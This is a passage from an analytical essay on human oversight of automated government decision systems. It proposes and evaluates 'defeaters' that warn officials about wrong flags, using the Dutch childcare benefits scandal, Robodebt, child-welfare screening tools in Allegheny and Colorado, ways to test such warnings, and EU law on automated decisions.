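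This assumption was also an output, and it was often wrong. A childcare provider could have confirmed that a parent had misunderstood an invoice, which would have been a good rebutting defeater for "deliberate intent". But the size of a repayment is hardly evidence of intent, because it depends mainly on how much childcare a family uses and how little it earns. Every such label would have needed the same undercutting warning, so it would have been simpler to abolish the rule.

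Most of the affected parents also probably did not come to the authority's attention through the risk model. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected 8,400 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The comparison is rough, because the monthly number may have varied and some of those parents may not have qualified for compensation. Still, many must have come to the authority's attention another way, for example through investigations of childcare agencies, where a defeater attached to the model's output would not have appeared.

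### Evidence that the tax authority did not want

Toeslagen usually asked parents for documents after the model selected an application, so parents did have a way to supply evidence. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp are right that documents from parents and childcare providers could have cleared many of the parents. However, Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what was missing or incorrect often got no answer, and that the authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. A parent who got no answer might send proof of address when the problem was an unsigned contract.

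The authority also had a financial reason to leave such misunderstandings uncorrected. Its fraud detection had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, and every successful defeater reduced the amount recovered. Even an official with good evidence, plenty of time and full power to decide would have worked against her division's target by clearing a parent.

Investigators sometimes found defeaters themselves but continued anyway. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff requested the data of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The internal report stated that they had found no link between nationality and misuse of the benefit, and that a shared location was a more likely connection. This finding, recorded in the authority's own files, was an undercutting defeater for the whole method, but a later request for data on 2016 still asked for applicants'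 nationalities.

Staff sometimes added the model's risk scores to these investigations as further information. While the model still used the nationality indicator, anyone who treated the shared nationality of a group of high-scoring foreign parents as a separate ground for suspicion was partly counting nationality twice. A note beside each score reading "already includes nationality" would have been a defeater that was easy to provide, and it might have helped staff who were willing to read it.

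People outside the tax authority had also warned the government. The National Ombudsman called its approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, van Dam (2020) presented the findings of the first parliamentary inquiry, which he chaired, and said that ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. These ministers and officials had independent evidence that the policy was hurting parents, so they were not epistemically dependent on a risk score. They did not act on that evidence for years.

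The proposed defeaters could have helped a parent whose application was correct but whom the model selected anyway. If the official had seen the reasons for the flag and told the parent exactly which document would settle the matter, she might have waited two weeks for her money instead of several months. That would have been worthwhile, but it would have fixed only a small part of what went wrong.

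More recent findings about the tax authority point to problems before any official sees an output. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025) concerns a different risk analysis system. The responsible state secretary, relying on a review by the accountants KPMG, had concluded that its use did not meet the privacy and security laws of the time. In October of the same year, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom published *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). It reports that the regulator had examined algorithms that the tax authority uses for tasks such as checking tax returns, and had found half of them unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax authority considers this exaggerated because the regulator's letter expressed serious doubts but reached no firm conclusion.

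If nobody has shown that a selection rule finds incorrect returns, officials have equal reason to doubt every flag, so warning them would not help. The tax authority would have to test the rule on a random sample of returns and drop it if it did no better than chance.

### Robodebt and income averaging

The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. The scheme compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no detailed records, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

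Suppose Ann earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income, which she reports truthfully. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, so averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing. Assume, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. She would have been entitled to only 100 dollars a fortnight on an income of 1,000. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bills her for 5,200 dollars that she does not owe.

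Two other people with the same annual income also reported zero while on benefits, but they were lying. Ben earned 2,000 dollars in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits and nothing in the rest of the year. Cath was on benefits for 13 fortnights and earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year.

| | Income per fortnight on benefits | Income per fortnight off benefits | Debt by averaging | True debt |
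|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0 | $2,000 | $5,200 | $0 |
| Ben | $2,000 | $0 | $5,200 | $6,500 |
| Cath | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,200 | $5,200 |

The rule produces the same debt for all three, but that debt is correct only for Cath, whose income was steady. The rule cannot distinguish honest recipients from dishonest ones because the annual figure does not show when anyone earned the money.

Ann's payslips are rebutting defeaters because they show that her wages stopped before her benefits began. But Ann had to find them herself, perhaps years later and from an employer that had gone out of business. If she couldn't find them, the system kept the averaged figure.

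Ben also had payslips, but if he didn't send them, he would pay 1,300 dollars less than he owed. A missing reply could therefore come from an honest person who had lost her records or from a dishonest one who wanted to pay less. Treating silence as confirmation of the averaged debt was wrong in both cases.

The government could have found an undercutting defeater without any help from recipients, because its own payment records showed that Ann had received benefits for only half the year. People commonly go on benefits when they lose work and leave them when they find it, so a change partway through the year is a good reason to doubt that income was steady. Software could have attached that warning to Ann's debt immediately. It would also have attached the warning to Ben's debt, and correctly, because averaging was unreliable for him too, even though he owed more than it suggested.

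Uncertainty estimates and outlier detection would have helped little with Robodebt, because it had no training cases from which new ones could differ, and its division of 26,000 by 26 was always accurate. Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* discusses Robodebt together with risk profiling systems in Denmark, France and the Netherlands, and describes it as issuing erroneous debts indiscriminately. The comparison is fair with regard to the harm to people on low incomes, but Robodebt was technically much cruder than the Dutch model, and an official could have found its error by hand.

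### What only stopping the scheme could change

For Robodebt, the undercutting warning would have applied to a very large share of the debts. A part-time worker who earned steady wages and reported them honestly would not normally have been in the scheme, since her reports matched her annual income. The people in the scheme had either misreported their income or earned it unevenly, and averaging alone could not separate the two groups. An official who saw "unreliable if income varied" beside nearly every debt would have been like one who knows that the algorithm flips a coin. The official should have ignored the averaged figure and asked for the fortnightly ones.

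Often no official reviewed a debt before the recipient heard about it, so there was no operator to receive a defeater. Better warnings also would not have made it lawful to base debts on averaged income. The Australian government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaged income was not a sufficient basis for a debt, and the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the scheme also found the practice unlawful.

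We can separate the harms that defeaters could prevent from the rest by imagining an official who knows every relevant fact about a case and asking what she could do. In the Netherlands, she could have released the payment of a parent whose application was correct, but she would still have had to reclaim 9,600 euros from the parents who were 100 euros short, given how the authority then applied the law. In Australia, she could have cancelled Ann's debt, corrected Ben's and confirmed Cath's, but only by using their actual fortnightly incomes, so the averaged figure would have played no part in the decision.

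The two systems therefore needed different remedies. Toeslagen could have kept using the Dutch model to choose which applications to check, provided that it removed nationality, showed officials the reasons for each flag and worked under a law that allowed for small mistakes. The use of income averaging to calculate debts had to stop. Investigators could still have used the mismatch between annual and fortnightly income to decide whom to ask for payslips and, if Ann and Ben had not replied, could have asked their employers for the wage records.

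## Evaluating defeaters in public services

The closest thing to a field test of defeaters was an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software that helps staff screen reports of child neglect displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the county's records in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to find out whether staff had followed those scores.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

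When somebody reports possible neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 Allegheny County gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses administrative records to estimate each child's chances of being placed outside the home and of being reported again, and shows the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

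For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could overlook a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker saw. They excluded reports that the county must investigate by law and reports on families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

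The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share investigated among reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried the label, and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

They were better at correcting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second.

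The results for scores that were too high are much less encouraging, with no clear sign that workers corrected them except among the highest scores. A false fraud flag is also an overestimate, so these results matter most to a benefits office. Even among the highest scores, workers followed most of the mistaken labels, although some of those families may have deserved only a slightly lower score.

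It is also unclear whether anyone noticed that a score was wrong. A worker who decided from the phone call alone would also have investigated the families whose scores were too low more often, because those families had more worrying histories. The workers responded to scores in general, so they cannot all have relied on the call alone. But they may have combined the score with their own impression of the family without suspecting a fault.

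In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still give a very inaccurate picture of a child, and the study does not show how workers handled such scores.

Nobody had designed a defeater for the workers, but they had the information from the call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history. A long list of earlier reports is good evidence against a low score, but a worker had to find it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information was a key reason for the result. They add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and that later recruits might do worse.

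The tool also did not show the inputs behind a score. If it had, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. Showing a defeater on the screen carries the same risk, since an official who sees one check may skip others.

### Later studies of the tool

The glitch affected the tool's first version. According to Allegheny County's *Methodology V2* (2019), that version ran until November 2018, and the second came with changes to the predictors, the modelling method and the county's policies on using the tool.

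Later interviews suggest that the workers understood the tool poorly. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that they had little or no opportunity to learn about it. They were concerned with a child's immediate safety, whereas the tool predicts proxies for harm much further in the future. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises two other studies of the same workers. One found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. In the other, workers considered the tool unreliable and played a game together to work out how it behaved.

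The difference in aims makes overrides hard to interpret. A worker may dismiss a score of 19 without having detected an error, because she accepts that the family is at high risk over the next two years but sees no danger this week.

Comparing workers does not help much either. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that calls reach workers according to their shifts, and different kinds of calls come in at different times. A worker who overrides the tool unusually often may just be getting different kinds of calls because they work on Saturdays.

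A randomised trial would have avoided this problem, but according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county decided against one, mainly for practical reasons. That evaluation used statistical comparisons instead, and Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) again compared reports from before and after the launch. The tool was still in use in 2022. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties were also using decision aids in child welfare (Allegheny County, 2024).

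### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) designed a trial run by a large Colorado county and analysed it in *Better Together*. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which new reports to investigate. For randomly selected households, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The software showed no score for the other households. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

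The teams investigated the same share of reports with and without the score, but they chose different families. Children in households with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six parts in advance but not the index itself, which is a reason for some caution about this borderline result.

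The teams' notes suggest that having the score led them to pay more attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains came mainly from complicated reports, including those the workers had said they were unsure about. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score mechanically, and concluded that workers who had the score probably did better.

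This trial tested a score, and it does not show whether workers can tell when a score is wrong. But an agency could copy much of the design to test a defeater. A household stayed in its group if it was reported again, so workers never saw scores for households in the comparison group during the trial. Investigators could not see the scores, so the scores could not influence their findings. The hospital records also covered children whom nobody had investigated.

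### How an agency could test a defeater

The easiest test is to replay old cases. An office runs the proposed check on flags that investigators have already settled and counts how often it would have produced a defeater. In the invented benefits office from earlier sections, where 980 of 1,140 flags are wrong, a search of the population register should find a record for 882 of the wrong flags and 32 of the right ones. If a replay finds a record for only 500 of the wrong ones, the office learns, without harm to any claimant, that its defeater is weaker than it thought.

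When the office replays a case, it has to use the data as they stood on the day of the flag. In Allegheny County, some recalculated inputs differed from the originals because the information about a family had since changed. A claimant who won an appeal may also have corrected her register entry after the flag. Replaying her case with today's register would then turn up a record that no official could have found at the time.

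A replay tests the evidence but not the official. To test the official too, the office can plant known errors in training cases. Luggage screeners already work with a similar technique called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes. Fictional threats are inserted into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them.

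A benefits office would write fictional claims, flag some correctly and others incorrectly, and attach defeaters to both kinds of flag. If every defeater in training came with an incorrect flag, officials would learn to follow defeaters automatically, which is no better than following flags automatically. The claims have to be fictional because a deliberately false flag could leave a real claimant unable to pay her rent. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised field trial of incorrect scores would have been unethical for much the same reason.

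People are more careful when they know they are being tested, so the office also needs a trial with real claims. The software would check the register for every flagged claim but show the result to only half the officials, chosen at random. It would also store the results it didn't show, so analysts could compare how the two groups decided claims with the same kind of record.

Randomising claims, as the Colorado trial did with households, would provide a larger sample than randomising officials, but it would probably make the defeater look less useful than it is. An official who sees a few useful register records will probably start looking them up for her other claims, which would make the two groups more alike. Randomising officials avoids most of this problem, but the office needs many officials and has to distribute claims at random so that no one gets all the Saturday cases.

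Withholding a defeater is harder to justify when it is strong. A claimant could lose her payments while the office's own computer holds a record in her favour. To avoid this, the official can enter a provisional decision, see the defeater, and then make a second decision, which is the only one that takes effect. The office can compare the two decisions, and every claimant gets the benefit of the evidence. But people tend to defend an answer they have already given, so the defeater may change fewer decisions than it would in ordinary work. Withholding a defeater at random seems acceptable when it is a vague warning whose value nobody knows yet.

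*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) recommends a similar progression for any system that people are supposed to oversee. Developers would run laboratory experiments first with lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if both sets of experiments went well, and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

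### What to count

Suppose the invented office runs its trial on 2,000 flagged claims and gets these results:

| | Officials without the defeater | Officials with the defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 860 | 860 |
| Wrong flags corrected | 430 (50%) | 602 (70%) |
| Right flags | 140 | 140 |
| Right flags overturned | 14 (10%) | 21 (15%) |
| Average time per claim | 20 minutes | 24 minutes |

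The defeater led to 172 more corrections and took an extra 67 hours, or about 23 minutes per additional correction, which seems worthwhile.

The seven additional right flags that officials overturned are harder to judge, because such a small difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with a conventional test, the office would need about 4,900 flagged claims in each group, and more if it randomised officials. Because right flags are rare in this office, it will be able to show the defeater's benefit long before it can rule out the harm.

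The totals also don't show who benefited. Suppose that 200 of the 860 wrongly flagged claimants in each group were born abroad. Without the defeater, officials corrected half of the wrong flags for foreign-born claimants and half for native-born claimants. With it, they corrected 502 of the 660 for native-born claimants (76%), but still only 100 of the 200 for those born abroad. Only native-born claimants benefited, perhaps because officials distrusted the register records of those born abroad.

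Many agencies would find it easier to count overrides, but the count can be very misleading. Suppose two offices each receive the same 1,140 flags and override 600 of them. The first office rejects 580 wrong flags and 20 right ones, while the second rejects 500 wrong flags and 100 right ones. Both have an override rate of 53%, but the second office did worse than if it had chosen 600 flags at random, which would have rejected about 516 wrong flags and 84 right ones.

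A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and the EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. We would expect that figure if the system were excellent and the officers attentive, but also if they clicked "accept" without reading.

Green reports that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the system too often. A manager following this guidance might encourage overrides for their own sake. But American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, which put more people in detention.

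### Outcomes that nobody observes

The table above assumes that the office knows which flags were wrong. Usually it finds out only when somebody investigates. The figures on services in Allegheny County have this gap because they cover only families an investigator visited.

When an official drops a correct flag, the office pays an irregular claim and nobody finds out. This gap makes a bad defeater look better than it is. A defeater that persuaded officials to drop every flag would appear to work very well, because decisions would be faster, with no complaints and hardly any appeals.

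To fill the gap, the office has to investigate some claims it would otherwise have left alone. In the trial above, officials with the defeater dropped 623 flags, 21 of which were correct. The office could afford to fully review 200 dropped flags, picked at random, and would expect to find about seven of the correct ones.

Reviewing claims that the system never flagged costs far more per error found. In the invented office, 1,000 full reviews would find only four or five irregular claims. The office still needs some of these reviews to learn whether a change to the system has made it miss more irregular claims. Nearly everyone in the sample will be honest, so the office should keep paying them during the review and check the records it already has before asking them for documents.

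The reviewers should not know whether the system flagged a claim or whether the first official saw a defeater. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement, in which two operators assess the same case in parallel without seeing each other's decisions.

A random sample may contain very few people from a small group. The office can correct this by reviewing, say, every seasonal worker's claim and one in ten of the rest. To estimate its overall error rate, it then has to count each reviewed claim from the rest ten times. The EDPS also warns that sampling happens after the event. It can show that the system harms seasonal workers, but people outside the sample may never get their money back.

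Sometimes an independent source covers everybody, as the hospital records did in Colorado. Employers' wage reports could do the same for undeclared income, though not for cash work, because they eventually arrive for all employees whether or not the office investigated them.

### What public bodies have measured

Public bodies have mostly measured things other than defeaters. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. As with the COMPAS explanations discussed earlier, showing an official that a system is biased may achieve little unless she objects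 to the bias.

From 2014 to 2019, the Polish public employment service used a profiling system that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but the EDPS reports that in practice they had too many clients and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Sterz and colleagues would call this a "pseudo-option", a choice that appears to give the operator influence but makes no real difference. A trial of defeaters in such an office would probably have found no effect, however good the defeaters were, and the right conclusion would have been that the managers' instructions needed to change.

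In Britain, the first problem is a lack of public information. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code*, cite a register of at least 55 automated systems that the government has used, many of them poorly understood. They propose compulsory impact assessments before the government buys or deploys such a system. These assessments could easily include the results of a replay.

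HMRC's Child Benefit checks, described earlier, are the closest thing to a test of a rebutting defeater in a benefits system, because the pilot included the wage check and the first rollout did not. But HMRC did not plan this as an experiment, and other things changed between the pilot and the rollout, so we cannot tell from comparing them how many errors the wage check would have prevented.

None of these exercises tested information designed to show officials when a particular output was wrong. The Colorado trial shows that a child welfare agency can randomise what its staff see while handling urgent cases, so not every agency can convincingly cite "practical reasons" for not doing the same.

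### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An official's signature may be enough to take a decision outside the article, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant credit.

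An agency therefore has a legal reason to find out how much its officials rely on a flag. But Article 22 does not specify what information an official needs in order to disagree with a flag.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide to disregard, override or reverse it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

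Article 14 does not mention defeaters, and a provider could plausibly comply without any. With only an override button and a manual listing the system's known weaknesses, an official could reverse a flag but would not know which flags to reverse. Defeaters would be a good way to make human oversight effective, because an official who sees that a claimant is still earning a British wage can interpret the flag "has left the country" much better than one who has only read the manual.

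Some providers will struggle to supply defeater information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, point out that a company that builds a recruitment system on another company's language model is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs. It would have the same difficulty listing the model's error modes. It could still add rebutting defeaters, such as a check of a candidate's qualifications against a university's records, because these do not depend on knowing why the model errs.

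The Act also covers only AI. Its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. The EDPS deliberately includes such software in its paper, though it says it is not offering a legal interpretation.

Much of that paper is a list of false assumptions about oversight, several of which apply directly to defeaters. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a human. It will do so only if somebody has built a mechanism for it. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue without handing over the case.

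Explanations do not always improve oversight. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a machine-learning system. They chose less accurately when the system recommended the wrong drug and gave a limited but easily understood explanation.

The EDPS also argues that oversight cannot make up for a defective system. Agencies that expect officials to catch errors may put less effort into testing the software. Defeaters could have the same effect, since a manager may feel less urgency about fixing a faulty data match once a warning appears beside it.

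### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green makes the strongest case against relying on human oversight. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" oversight. None requires agencies to test, before adopting a system, whether people can oversee it.

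He thinks most of them can't. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He acknowledges the Allegheny study as evidence against this, but regards it as an exception.

Green also objects that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system bear more responsibility than the detective who believed the match.

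In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, provided that each score came with a list of concerns about the tool. Green objects that this leaves judges with conflicting guidance. Like the blanket warnings discussed earlier, the list is also the same for every defendant, so a judge cannot use it to decide which scores to doubt.

Defeaters are meant to avoid this weakness, so Green's evidence counts against them less than it may seem to. One of his main arguments is that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. That is true for an official who sees only a score. An official with a rebutting defeater has an easier task, because she only has to decide whether a wage record is compatible with the claim that somebody has emigrated. Most of the research Green cites did not give people anything like a defeater.

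But that is a reason to test defeaters, and Green would be right not to take them on trust. He wants agencies to bear the burden of proof by publishing evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. Defeaters have not met that burden. They could also make false reassurance worse, because an agency that shows its officials many warnings can answer critics more easily than one that shows none, even if the officials never read them.

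Green's remedy is too strict in one respect. He argues that if policymakers would not trust an algorithm without a large number of overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. In the invented office, officials ought to reject 86% of the flags. Green is surely right if a flag suspends somebody's payments. But if a flag only prompts an official to spend two minutes looking at a register, a tool that finds 160 irregular claims among 1,140 flags may be well worth having.

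Waiting for evidence can also do harm. When evidence is missing and a decision calls for discretion, Green would leave it to people alone. In the Colorado trial, people decided alone in the comparison group, and the children in that group had more hospital admissions for injuries. The trial's results, which came out after Green's article, are the sort of evidence he was asking for, but they concern a single county and a tool that its workers already understood fairly well.

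Before launch, an agency can use replays and fictional claims to test whether a defeater is informative and whether officials understand it, but it cannot test whether they will still read it after a year of false alarms. The sensible compromise is to start in a few offices and write down beforehand what result would end the trial, such as finding that officials with the defeater correct no more wrong flags than their colleagues without it.

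Green's proposal for public approval would fit this well. He models it on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. A council could approve a benefits system for one year on the same terms and, before renewing its consent, ask how many wrong flags had been corrected.
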